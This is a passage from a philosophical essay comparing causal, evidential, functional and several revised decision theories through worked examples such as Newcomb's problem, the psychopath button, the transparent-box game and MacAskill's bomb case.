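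A CDT agent can learn what its acts cause from randomised trials, and an EDT agent can use ordinary statistics. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent should find out what depends on a procedure's output. FDT gives plausible advice when these dependencies are obvious, as with exact copies, but in other cases its relevance set is only as definite as the diagram someone supplies.

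### Averaging EDT and CDT

Kment doesn't need a notion of "the same procedure". What matters on this theory is whether facts beyond your influence determine your choice.

A fact is unaffected if your decision has no causal influence on it. Barring backward causation, the past and the laws of nature are unaffected. Kment holds that you should never evaluate an act by imagining that the unaffected facts are different. On this view, you should therefore evaluate each act assuming that the unaffected facts permit it.

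If those facts determine your choice, they permit only the act you will in fact do. Assuming that they permit one-boxing then amounts to assuming that you will take one box, which is how EDT evaluates it. If the facts leave your choice open, they permit both acts. The assumption then tells you nothing new, and you keep your present credences, as in CDT. Kment proves that the general rule is a weighted average:

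U(A) = w × (EDT's value of A if the facts determine the choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value of A if they don't)

Here w is your credence that the unaffected facts determine whether you do A, given that they permit A.

Take Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that the facts determine your choice, and that this is independent of what you choose and what is in the box. You also give one-boxing and the million a credence of 0.5 each. The weight w is then 1/3, because when you evaluate an act you set aside the possibility that the facts rule it out. The values are

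one box: 1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 = about $663,300

two boxes: 1/3 × $11,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 = about $337,700

One-boxing is better whenever w exceeds 1/980, which in this example requires a credence in determination of only about 0.002. Kment presents Newcomb cases as support for CDT, but with these payoffs the theory recommends two-boxing only to people who are almost certain that nothing determines their choice.

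The weighted average also counts the correlation between smoking and the lesion. With the earlier utilities, EDT ranks abstaining above smoking by 5 and CDT ranks smoking above abstaining by 1, so Kment's theory recommends abstaining if w is more than 1/6. For someone equally likely to smoke or abstain, w passes 1/6 when their credence in determination is above about 0.29. Many people who believe in determinism would meet this condition. Causal theorists can therefore accuse Kment's theory of superstition, as they do EDT, and it needs the tickle defence as much as EDT does.

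However, its recommendations don't always match EDT's when determinism is likely. Suppose you can assert or deny a deterministic theory L, and you care only about being right. A random device has selected one of three possibilities. There is a 60% chance that L is true and the past ensures that you will deny it, and a 10% chance that L is true and the past ensures that you will assert it. Otherwise L is false, nothing determines your choice, and you have a 1 in 7 chance of asserting L. People who assert L are right 70% of the time, and people who deny it are right 30% of the time, so EDT recommends asserting it.

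To evaluate asserting L, Kment excludes the first possibility because it rules out asserting L. The remaining two have chances of 10% and 30%, so L is true with probability 1/4. To evaluate denying L, Kment excludes the second possibility, which leaves 60% and 30%, so L is false with probability 1/3. The theory therefore recommends denying L, which Kment finds plausible on reflection. An evidentialist will reply with the old objection that if causal theorists chose rationally, they would be richer.

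The objection Kment discusses at most length is that the values of acts can jump suddenly. Suppose you are certain that the unaffected facts give one of the two acts in Newcomb's problem a chance of 0.9999 but leave the other possible. If your credence that the million is in the box is 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Raising the chance to 0.99999, or even closer to 1, changes neither value. But if you become certain that the unaffected facts fully determine your choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000.

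Kment replies that the values jump because they depend on credences that also jump. As long as both acts remain possible, you can infer nothing about the box from learning that the facts permit one-boxing. Once the facts determine your choice, you can infer that you will take one box. This explains the jump, but a critic can ask why a chance of 0.0001 should make so much difference to which facts you hold fixed. If your confidence that the facts determine your choice changes gradually, there is no jump, since the weights also change gradually.

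### Psychopath Button

Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws led Kment to revise CDT. A different counterexample, by the philosopher Andy Egan, motivates theories that give no special role to determinism. In Egan's case, Paul must decide whether to press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

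*Egan and Agents* assigns a value of 20 to Paul killing all psychopaths and surviving, −100 to his dying with them, and 0 to leaving everyone alive. Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, and would be 0.9 if he pressed the button and 0.05 if he refrained. These credences are lower than the paper's so that CDT recommends pressing, which it does only if his present credence is below 1/6.

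CDT: press = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 20 = 8

EDT: press = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88

Refraining is worth 0 on both theories, so CDT tells Paul to press and EDT tells him not to. Most people agree with EDT.

The pair of pressing and dying belongs to both C and E. Paul can die only if he presses, so the danger counts even under CDT. But CDT assigns pressing a 0.1 probability of death, while EDT assigns it 0.9. If CDT is negligent here, it is in giving this correlation too little weight, which a list of the pairs that count can't show.

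### News about what you can improve

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow proposes a version of CDT on which Paul should not press the button, but an agent in Newcomb's problem should still take both boxes. Gallow ignores the news an act carries about what the world has already provided, such as a million dollars in a box, but counts the news it carries about how much good the act itself will do.

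For two acts A and B, let K range over the states that the agent can't influence. The improvement that A offers over B, judged by someone who has just chosen A, is

I(A over B) = sum over K of P(K|A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)]

where V(A, K) is the value of doing A in state K. The improvement that B offers over A uses P(K|B) instead. Gallow prefers whichever act gives better news about its own improvement.

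For Paul, the two figures are

press over refrain: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88

refrain over press: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−20) = −14

Each act is evidence that the other would probably have been better, but the news is much worse if Paul presses, so he should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. The evidence about the million therefore makes no difference, and Gallow recommends taking both. The subtraction in the formula cancels anything whose value is the same whichever act the agent chooses. If Paul also disliked being a psychopath for its own sake, that dislike would cancel too, even though his choice would still be evidence about whether he is one.

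When Death is looking for Tereza, the rule's advice, unlike CDT's, doesn't change as she becomes surer of what she will do. If the predictions are 99% accurate, staying in Damascus is worse than fleeing by 8.8 on average given that she stays, while fleeing is worse than staying by 10.8 given that she flees. The rule recommends staying because its shortfall is smaller.

With three or more options, the comparisons can form a circle. In one of Gallow's examples, box P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15. Barnett, who agrees with Gallow about choices between two options, accepts circular preferences. Gallow thinks they are irrational, so he goes through the comparisons from strongest to weakest and drops any that would complete a circle. The agent would then prefer P to Q and Q to R, and ignore the preference for R over P.

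This remedy has a consequence that many causal theorists won't want to accept. Suppose a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects you not to point to. Her predictions are always correct for people who point with their left hand, but only half the time for people who point with their right. Pointing with your right hand costs $5. People who use their left hand always get nothing, and people who use their right get $45 on average. Gallow recommends using the right hand, although pointing to the same box with the left would leave you $5 better off wherever the predictor put the money.

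Gallow answers that every option here has some rival that the agent has reason to prefer, so being dominated can't rule an option out. This describes the case fairly, but it means Gallow recommends a dominated act whose followers end up richer, while rejecting one-boxing because it is dominated and not counting one-boxers' greater wealth in its favor. On this theory, the cases differ because the agent has a reason against each left-handed choice, namely that another box is better, and has no such reason against taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

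### Equal credences

*Egan and Agents* tries to get the same verdicts by repairing EDT. When the choice is misleading evidence about a causally independent feature, the repair equalises the agent's credences in that feature. To test whether the evidence is misleading, the agent supposes first that the feature is present and then that it is absent, and asks each time whether EDT compares the acts misleadingly.

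If the chocolate lover is in the bodily state that leads to migraines, EDT makes abstaining look better than it is, because it treats abstaining as a sign that the state is absent. If they aren't in that state, EDT makes eating chocolate look worse than it is. Either way, EDT relies on a difference between the acts that the agent knows doesn't exist.

If Paul is a psychopath, pressing would kill him and refraining wouldn't, as EDT implies, but EDT overstates the danger if he isn't one. So he shouldn't choose an act because it would be evidence about whether he is a psychopath, but he should still consider that pressing will kill him if he is.

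The agent uses the equalised credence, which by default is the average of their conditional credences, for this decision only. In the paper's version of the chocolate case, a migraine is worth −100 and chocolate is worth 1. The agent's credence in the bodily state is 0.9 given eating and 0.2 given abstaining. These average 0.55, so eating is worth −54 and abstaining −55. Paul's credences of 0.9 and 0.05 average 0.475, which makes pressing worth −37, so he should refrain.

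In the chocolate case, the choice of common credence doesn't matter, because eating is better by 1 whatever the credence is. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the corrected theory recommends taking both boxes. For Paul, the choice does matter. Pressing is worth 20 − 120c, where c is the common credence, so he should press if c is below 1/6. If c were his present credence of 0.1, he should press. *Egan and Agents* rejects using his present credence, partly because it gives this verdict, and allows Paul to use a figure as high as 0.9 if he is cautious about risk. It requires only that the credence be the same for each option.

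Taking a simple average also makes the advice depend on how one counts the options. Suppose Paul can refrain by walking out through any of nine doors, all equally good, and each choice would leave his credence that he is a psychopath at 0.05. The average over all ten options is 0.135, and pressing is now worth 3.8. But the number of doors can't make it rational for Paul to press. The improvement rule avoids this problem, since Gallow proves that adding duplicates of an option never changes what the rule recommends about the others.

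### Causation from the agent's standpoint

The theories so far take as given which correlations are causal, and then ask which others to count. Huw Price, who invented the chocolate lover, questions this order. In *Agency and probabilistic causality*, he argued that a theory of causation based on probabilities should appeal to the standpoint of an agent. Roughly, A causes O if doing A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about O. The agent judges this from the probabilities that make sense to use while deliberating.

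According to *Egan and Agents*, Price argues that a chocolate lover should ignore the correlation between eating chocolate and getting migraines. Someone who gives up chocolate to avoid evidence of a coming migraine does so for a reason unrelated to their bodily state, while most other abstainers may simply not have wanted chocolate. Statistics about abstainers in general therefore don't tell this agent how likely they are to be in that state. On Price's account of causation, the same reasoning explains why chocolate isn't a cause of migraines.

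If Price is right, what an agent can sensibly count while deliberating helps determine what is a cause, so one can't first establish what is in C and then use it to check whether R is too small or too large. The lower bound would still be true, but it would be much less useful in arguments, because people who disagreed about R would often disagree about C too.

In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box because they want the evidence that it holds a million isn't an unusual one-boxer, so their reason doesn't weaken the correlation. A follower of Price could then say that one-boxing is an effective way to get the million, and in that sense a cause of it. Most causal theorists would take this as a reason to reject the account, since the prediction came before the choice. Others object that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, and that many causes, such as the collision of two stars,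 are beyond any agent's power.

Paul's case raises a further difficulty. If he refrains partly to avoid evidence that he is a psychopath, he too has an unusual reason, and Price's argument seems to imply that he should ignore the link between pressing and being a psychopath. He would then have no reason not to press. *Egan and Agents* replies on EDT's behalf that the only relevant probability Paul doesn't know is how likely he is to be a psychopath if he refrains for this reason. He still knows that he is probably a psychopath if he presses, and that he will survive if he refrains, whatever his reasons. These two facts are enough to decide against pressing.

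### Conditioning or intervening, and on what

Even without Price's account, what belongs to C depends on what one imagines changing. Mechanised causal graphs make this explicit by adding a second node for each variable, which represents the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule, and for a prediction it is the predictor's forecasting method.

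In the graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to both the decision and the predictor's mechanism. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* distinguishes three theories by what each does to the graph.

| Theory | Operation | Result in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision | The decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction |
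| CDT | Intervenes on the decision | The arrow from rule to decision disappears, and the prediction stays as it was |
| FDT | Intervenes on the decision rule | The decision and the prediction both change |

In the two-run game, the result also depends on whether a change to the decision rule is understood as physical or logical. A physical change alters only the rule in your own machine, while a logical change alters what the source code does wherever it runs. FDT recommends sending the $1,000,000 because it uses the logical reading.

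FDT therefore departs from CDT in two separate ways: it intervenes on the agent's rule, and it understands that intervention logically. A theory could make only the first change. It would take one box in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor responds physically to the agent's rule, but it would keep the $1,000 when playing against its copy. Predictions and copies thus involve different kinds of correlation, although both are usually used to argue for the same theory. The paper also describes a theory that conditions on the rule instead of intervening on it. This theory takes one box and cooperates with copies. It needs only ordinary statistics, so it avoids FDT's problem of discovering logical dependences.

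The classification doesn't cover every theory in this section. Kment's rule would condition on the decision in one part of the calculation and intervene on it in another. Gallow's rule can't be represented as a single operation on the graph, because each act's score depends on what the alternative would have achieved.

The table below applies each theory's rule to four kinds of correlation. A bodily common cause is something like a lesion or a gene that the agent can't detect by introspection, and the copy is exact.

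| Theory | Effect of the act | Bodily common cause | Prediction | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Counts | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| EDT | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Timeless decision theory and FDT | Counts | Ignores | Counts if the predictor models the procedure | Counts |
| Kment | Counts | Counts with weight w | Counts with weight w | Counts with weight w |
| Gallow | Counts | Counts only as news about how much the act improves things | Same | Same |
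| *Egan and Agents* | Counts | Gives it equal credence for every act | Same | Same |
| EDT with Price's view of deliberation | Counts | Ignores | Counts | Counts |

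## Policies chosen in advance and the two bounds

According to Barnett, FDT counts every causal dependence and only evidential ones, which would mean that it satisfies C ⊆ R ⊆ E. This description fits as long as the agent doesn't know what the predictor forecast. But FDT gives the same advice to an agent who can see the result of the forecast, and in that case it seems to break both bounds.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

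Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the other only if she forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Her forecasts are 99% accurate. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

The probability of the million is now 1 for both one-boxing and two-boxing, whether one conditions on the act or intervenes on it. The pair of one-boxing and the million is therefore in neither E nor C. It isn't in the repaired set E* either, because the million is certain given every background state. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, which gives the agent $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because it evaluates each output of the agent's procedure as if the agent hadn't yet looked.

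The case for FDT's advice comes from comparing 1,000 people who would leave the $1,000 if they saw both boxes full with 1,000 people who would take it. Everyone in both groups would take the $1,000 if they saw that the second box was empty.

| | See both boxes full | Each then gets | See an empty box | Each then gets | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave the $1,000 | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
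| Would take both boxes | 10 | $1,001,000 | 990 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* bases its argument mainly on the last column. It adds that CDT and EDT agents who heard about the game in time would bind themselves to leave the $1,000, and argues that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to do the act without being bound. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million leads them to take both boxes.

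The paper also compares the game with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver will take them to the city only if they promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the hitchhiker is already safe, so CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay. Because they know this, they can't promise honestly, and they nearly always die. The rescue corresponds to the million in the game. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes in the game, and the paper concludes that intuitions about these cases depend too much on framing to be trusted.

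People may instead think the hitchhiker should pay because the hitchhiker made a promise or is indebted to the driver for the rescue. Under CDT, a hitchhiker who values keeping the promise at more than $1,000 should also pay. The two cases match only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing except money and survival, and it is much less obvious that such a person should pay.

### A bomb in plain view

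William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case with higher stakes, in which you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

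CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left. If your procedure outputs "Left", then the simulation almost certainly did so too, and Left is empty. If your life is worth V dollars to you, FDT compares

Left: −V / 10²⁴

Right: −$100

Left wins unless V is more than $10²⁶. *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1* defends FDT's advice with the same arithmetic.

Given what you can see, though, the probability of death is 1 if you take Left and 0 if you take Right. The pair of taking Left and dying is in both C and E, at the greatest possible strength. FDT gives death a weight of 1/10²⁴, so it meets the lower bound if we check only which pairs count. But in substance it overrides the most important known effect of the act. It also counts a correlation between taking Left and finding Left empty, even though you can see that it isn't. If the bounds apply to your act at the time you choose, FDT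 is both negligent and superstitious.

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield, you should choose the act that yields the most. Defenders reply that this objection leaves out how the case arises. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook the assumed dependence between the agent and the predictor.

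A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that much depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the predictor learned only what you do when Left is empty. If you then see a bomb, she has made a rare mistake, and a theory that evaluates policies can agree that you should take Right. The case counts against FDT only if the simulation also saw a bomb. But then you might be the simulation, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. People who are sure to take Left almost never see a bomb in real life, so any of them who sees one should conclude that they are probably being simulated. MacAskill rules out this possibility by stipulating that you are certain what your act would cause.

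### Schwarz's criticism

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz published objections he had made as a referee of the FDT paper. In one of his cases, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who would pay, and you are certain this will never happen again. FDT tells you to refuse, since people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

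Another commenter objected that FDT would pay if the blackmailer were fallible enough. Suppose ruin would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens every payer but threatens each refuser only with probability e. Refusers then lose $100,000 × e on average and payers lose $1, so FDT refuses only if e is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz accepts this, but his objection requires only one possible case in which the blackmailer is that reliable.

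Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on which people are compared. Among people who see two full boxes, those who take both are $1,000 richer, and among people who receive a threat, those who pay avoid ruin. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive threats or see empty boxes. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems came about. He says he can't prove that this is the better test.

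The table for the transparent boxes shows the same kind of reversal as Wells's game with the coloured light. Wells compared all players, whatever light they saw, to show that EDT does worse. In the transparent game, that comparison favours FDT, and causal theorists prefer to compare people who saw the same thing. This is consistent, because a fair coin gave Wells's players equal chances, whereas the predictor gives one-boxers better boxes. But causal theorists then have to defend the view that a predictor's response to you is a matter of luck.

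In Schwarz's Procreation case, you are deciding whether to have a child, which would make you miserable, and you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to you, a life with a child 60 and never existing 0, and your credence that your father followed FDT is 0.5. CDT recommends staying childless, since 100 is more than 60. But if FDT gave that advice, your father might have followed it too, and there would be a 0.5 chance that you never existed. Staying childless is then worth only 50, which is less than 60, so FDT recommends having the child.

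*The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1* calls this case unfair because it ties an agent's existence to FDT's advice in particular. If your father had instead shared your theory, CDT agents would not exist. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that CDT agents fare better, but FDT's recommendation is just as odd as before. You would have children and make yourself miserable to secure your existence, even though you already exist and staying childless couldn't change that.

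Schwarz suggests that another way to build agents who resist blackmail is to give them different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. He also finds it odd that FDT evaluates refusing mainly by situations in which no threat arrives and so nobody refuses anything. He concludes that FDT can't be evaluating the act of refusing.

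### Evaluating a policy

Many defenders would agree. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe, such as "leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full". In a footnote, *Functional Decision Theory* favors a version of the theory that chooses policies. Before the agent looks, the probability of the million is about 0.99 given the policy of leaving the $1,000 and 0.01 given the policy of taking both. So the agent's earlier evidential set contains the correlation that is missing from its present one.

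Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, puts the defence in terms of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. Updateless decision theory chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the agent's prior, meaning their credences before the observation. Demski argues that every decision problem should come with a "construction", a procedure that would put agents into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across everything the procedure can produce. MacAskill mentions the predictor's error rate when he describes Bomb, so his description already refers to the far more common cases in which people who would take Left find it empty.

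MacAskill objected that the prior is a poor guide. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. The prior favours avocado, yet you should choose hummus. Demski answers that even according to the prior, the policy "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "always take avocado". An updateless agent can therefore learn from experience. It departs from ordinary advice only when, as in problems with predictors, what it would do after one observation affects how likely that observation is, or what happens to it after a different one.

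MacAskill proposes to evaluate acts and agents separately. On his "global" version of CDT, taking the bomb box is the wrong act, even if the best kind of agent to be is one who would take it. He therefore rejects the policy theorists' principle that you should do whatever the best policy prescribes. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) keeps FDT's advice but bases it on something like cooperation with your past self, a consideration it places outside decision theory.

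### Testing theories like medicines

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) tries to justify the principle MacAskill rejects. Greene thinks one should test decision theories as a pharmacist tests medicines, by varying one thing, controlling for the rest and recording the results. The tests are thought experiments in which the agents' credences match the true chances by stipulation. The results in Newcomb's problem depend on what one varies.

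| What the experiment varies | What it controls for | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act | Whatever the act isn't evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
| The decision theory | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box |

The third experiment uses only causal relations, so Greene thinks one-boxing is compatible with the aims of CDT. On this view, the two sides disagree about the independent variable, and the definition of expected utility is a distraction. The experiment also favours smoking in the lesion case, because a person's decision theory has no effect on whether they develop the lesion.

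Greene excludes cases that reward or punish agents for the decision theory they follow. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that isn't evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Newcomb's problem is not excluded, because the predictor responds to the act she expects, however the agent arrives at it.

Greene's approach has a limit that FDT lacks. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced it, so the experiment would test whatever produced the agent instead. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, so Greene's argument gives you a reason to take Left only if she lived late enough for your decision theory to affect her simulation.

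Choosing the time from which to evaluate a plan is also difficult. David Gauthier proposed following a plan if adopting it at some earlier time would have maximised expected utility, but he didn't say which time. This matters because taking one box is the better plan when evaluated before the forecast, while taking both is better when evaluated afterwards. Edward McClennen's proposal uses the time when the agent actually settled on a plan, which doesn't help people who first hear about the predictor when they see the boxes. Christopher Meacham uses the credences the agent would have with no evidence. Such an agent doesn't know whether the forecast has happened yet, and on a causal reading should plan to take one box only if the chance that it is still to come exceeds about 0.001. Greene's earlier dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), recommends the plans that would have been best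 "at the beginning". The later paper finds none of the proposals by Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham entirely satisfactory.

### Intervening on the policy

Barnett makes the idea precise with a causal diagram. An arrow runs from the agent's policy to their act and another runs from the policy to the prediction. The value of an act is then

V(A) = sum over outcomes of P(O|do policy A) × U(O)

where "policy A" means being the kind of agent who does A in this problem. Barnett calls this policy-based CDT. It uses the same diagram as CDT but intervenes at an earlier point, so the prediction changes with the policy. Barnett thinks this avoids FDT's impossible suppositions, since the agent could have been a different kind of agent.

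With transparent boxes, the theory also needs a rule about which observations the agent should condition on. If the agent conditions on seeing the million, the probability that the million is there is 1 under either policy, and one-boxing loses its advantage. Barnett accepts that agents should refuse to condition on some of their observations, and argues that this lets them give reliable assurances.

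But acting as you would have planned to act isn't always wise, as an example that Barnett develops from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you preregistered last year, you get $100 off. You can't remember whether you did, and your credence that you did is p. Signing up is worth

50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50

The best plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. But if p is 0.2, someone who signs up because that was the best plan should expect to lose $30. This is a counterexample to the principle that you should act as you would have bound yourself to act.

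Policy-based CDT gives the right advice here, because Barnett lets the policy cover only the present decision and treats the preregistration as independent of that policy. Barnett answers the complaint that this is ad hoc by saying that genuine uncertainty about your past act already implies that you don't control it through your present policy. This has the awkward result that the theory treats a stranger's past prediction, but not your own past act, as varying with your policy.

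Barnett also has to explain how an agent can choose a policy that the predictor has already examined. Barnett's answer is that a policy is just a list of acts for different problems, so anyone free to choose the act is free to choose the policy. This seems too quick. You can choose what to do now, but the predictor responded to what you were like last week, which is when Barnett's intervention takes place. The formula gives what would have followed if you had been different then, but it doesn't show that any choice you can still make would have that effect.

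### Making everyone follow a theory

Sjölander uses structural equations to describe an experiment much like Greene's. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for every other influence on it. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms. The variable D is the decision theory the agent follows. The performance of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got everyone to follow d, for example through education.

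Sjölander compares EDT, CDT and personal decision theory, which looks only at the agent's own case. The results rest on two assumptions:

1. Followers of each theory have correct values for the expectations that the theory tells them to use.
2. The theory has no direct effect on utility. In symbols, U(a, d) = U(a), so once the act is fixed, it makes no difference which theory led to it.

The first assumption implies that all followers of EDT choose the same act, and so do all followers of CDT, because both theories use population averages. Under both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. This follows because, if only the act matters, a theory's performance is the average utility of the acts it leads to, and people who know exactly what each act would bring them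 choose the best one. The theorem is valid, but it assumes that followers of personal decision theory know far more than followers of the other theories.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor responds to people's decision theories, perhaps by observing their body language or neural activity. The theory then affects the money by a route that bypasses the act. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Followers of CDT and personal decision theory take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. CDT's advantage over EDT is then

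$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

which is positive only if Δ is below 0.001. If Δ is 0.98, EDT leads by $979,000. Sjölander assumes that people who follow personal decision theory are as likely as followers of CDT to get a two-boxing forecast, so they do equally badly, although they know what is in the box.

Applying the second assumption to Newcomb's problem means assuming that Δ is 0, so that converting everyone to CDT would not change any forecast. One-boxers who appeal to success deny this, so the theorem gives no independent support to two-boxing. Greene's fairness condition is weaker than Sjölander's assumption because it allows a theory to affect the outcome through predictions of the act.

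Sjölander's analysis also exposes a gap in Greene's argument. Greene infers from the predictor's accuracy that people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. But a predictor can be accurate about people as they are without responding to a change in their theory. Neal's predictor, for example, relies on facts such as birthplace and height. If officials converted everyone to EDT, those facts would stay the same and so would the forecasts. Δ would be 0, and the experiment that varies the theory would favour taking both boxes.

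A theory that recommends randomising can do better than either. Suppose people who take both boxes with probability p get a two-boxing forecast with probability p². The best value of p is then 0.0005, which yields $1,000,000.25 on average, 25 cents more than always taking one box.

### Bounds for a time and an object

The two bounds can accommodate all this if one states them for a particular object of evaluation x, such as an act, a policy or a theory, and a particular time t:

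C(x, t) ⊆ R(x, t) ⊆ E(x, t)

For the million in the transparent game, with a predictor who responds to policies, this gives:

| What one evaluates, and when | Probability of the million given one-boxing | Given two-boxing | In E? | In C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act, after looking | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| The policy, after the forecast but before looking | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| The policy, before the forecast | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |

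An agent who adopts the one-boxing policy before the forecast violates neither bound, and a causal theorist can approve of adopting it. Similarly, in Bomb, someone who adopts, before the predictor runs her simulation, the policy of taking Left is right to put the probability of death at 1/10²⁴.

Relativising the bounds in this way makes them much weaker. By themselves, they no longer forbid any act, because taking Left violates them when evaluated as an act but satisfies them when evaluated as part of a policy. Anyone who accuses an agent of negligence or superstition must now specify what is being evaluated and from what time, and the bounds don't determine either. The failed attempts to fix a time for evaluating plans suggest that it is hard to do so without simply choosing the time that gives the verdict one wants.

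A policy theorist also needs the principle that you should do what the best policy prescribes, which doesn't follow from the bounds. The argument for the upper bound began from the premise that an outcome favours one act over another only if its probability differs between them. A policy theorist can accept this premise for policies, but must then explain why an agent who sees the million should act on a difference in probability that has disappeared.

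Applying the bounds only to acts at the moment of choice also has drawbacks. Agents who do so will pay for blindfolds, bind themselves in advance when they can, and usually leave the transparent game with $1,000. Defenders of FDT can compare the person facing the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost, but unlike the gambler, that person still has a decision to make and can pay $100 to live.
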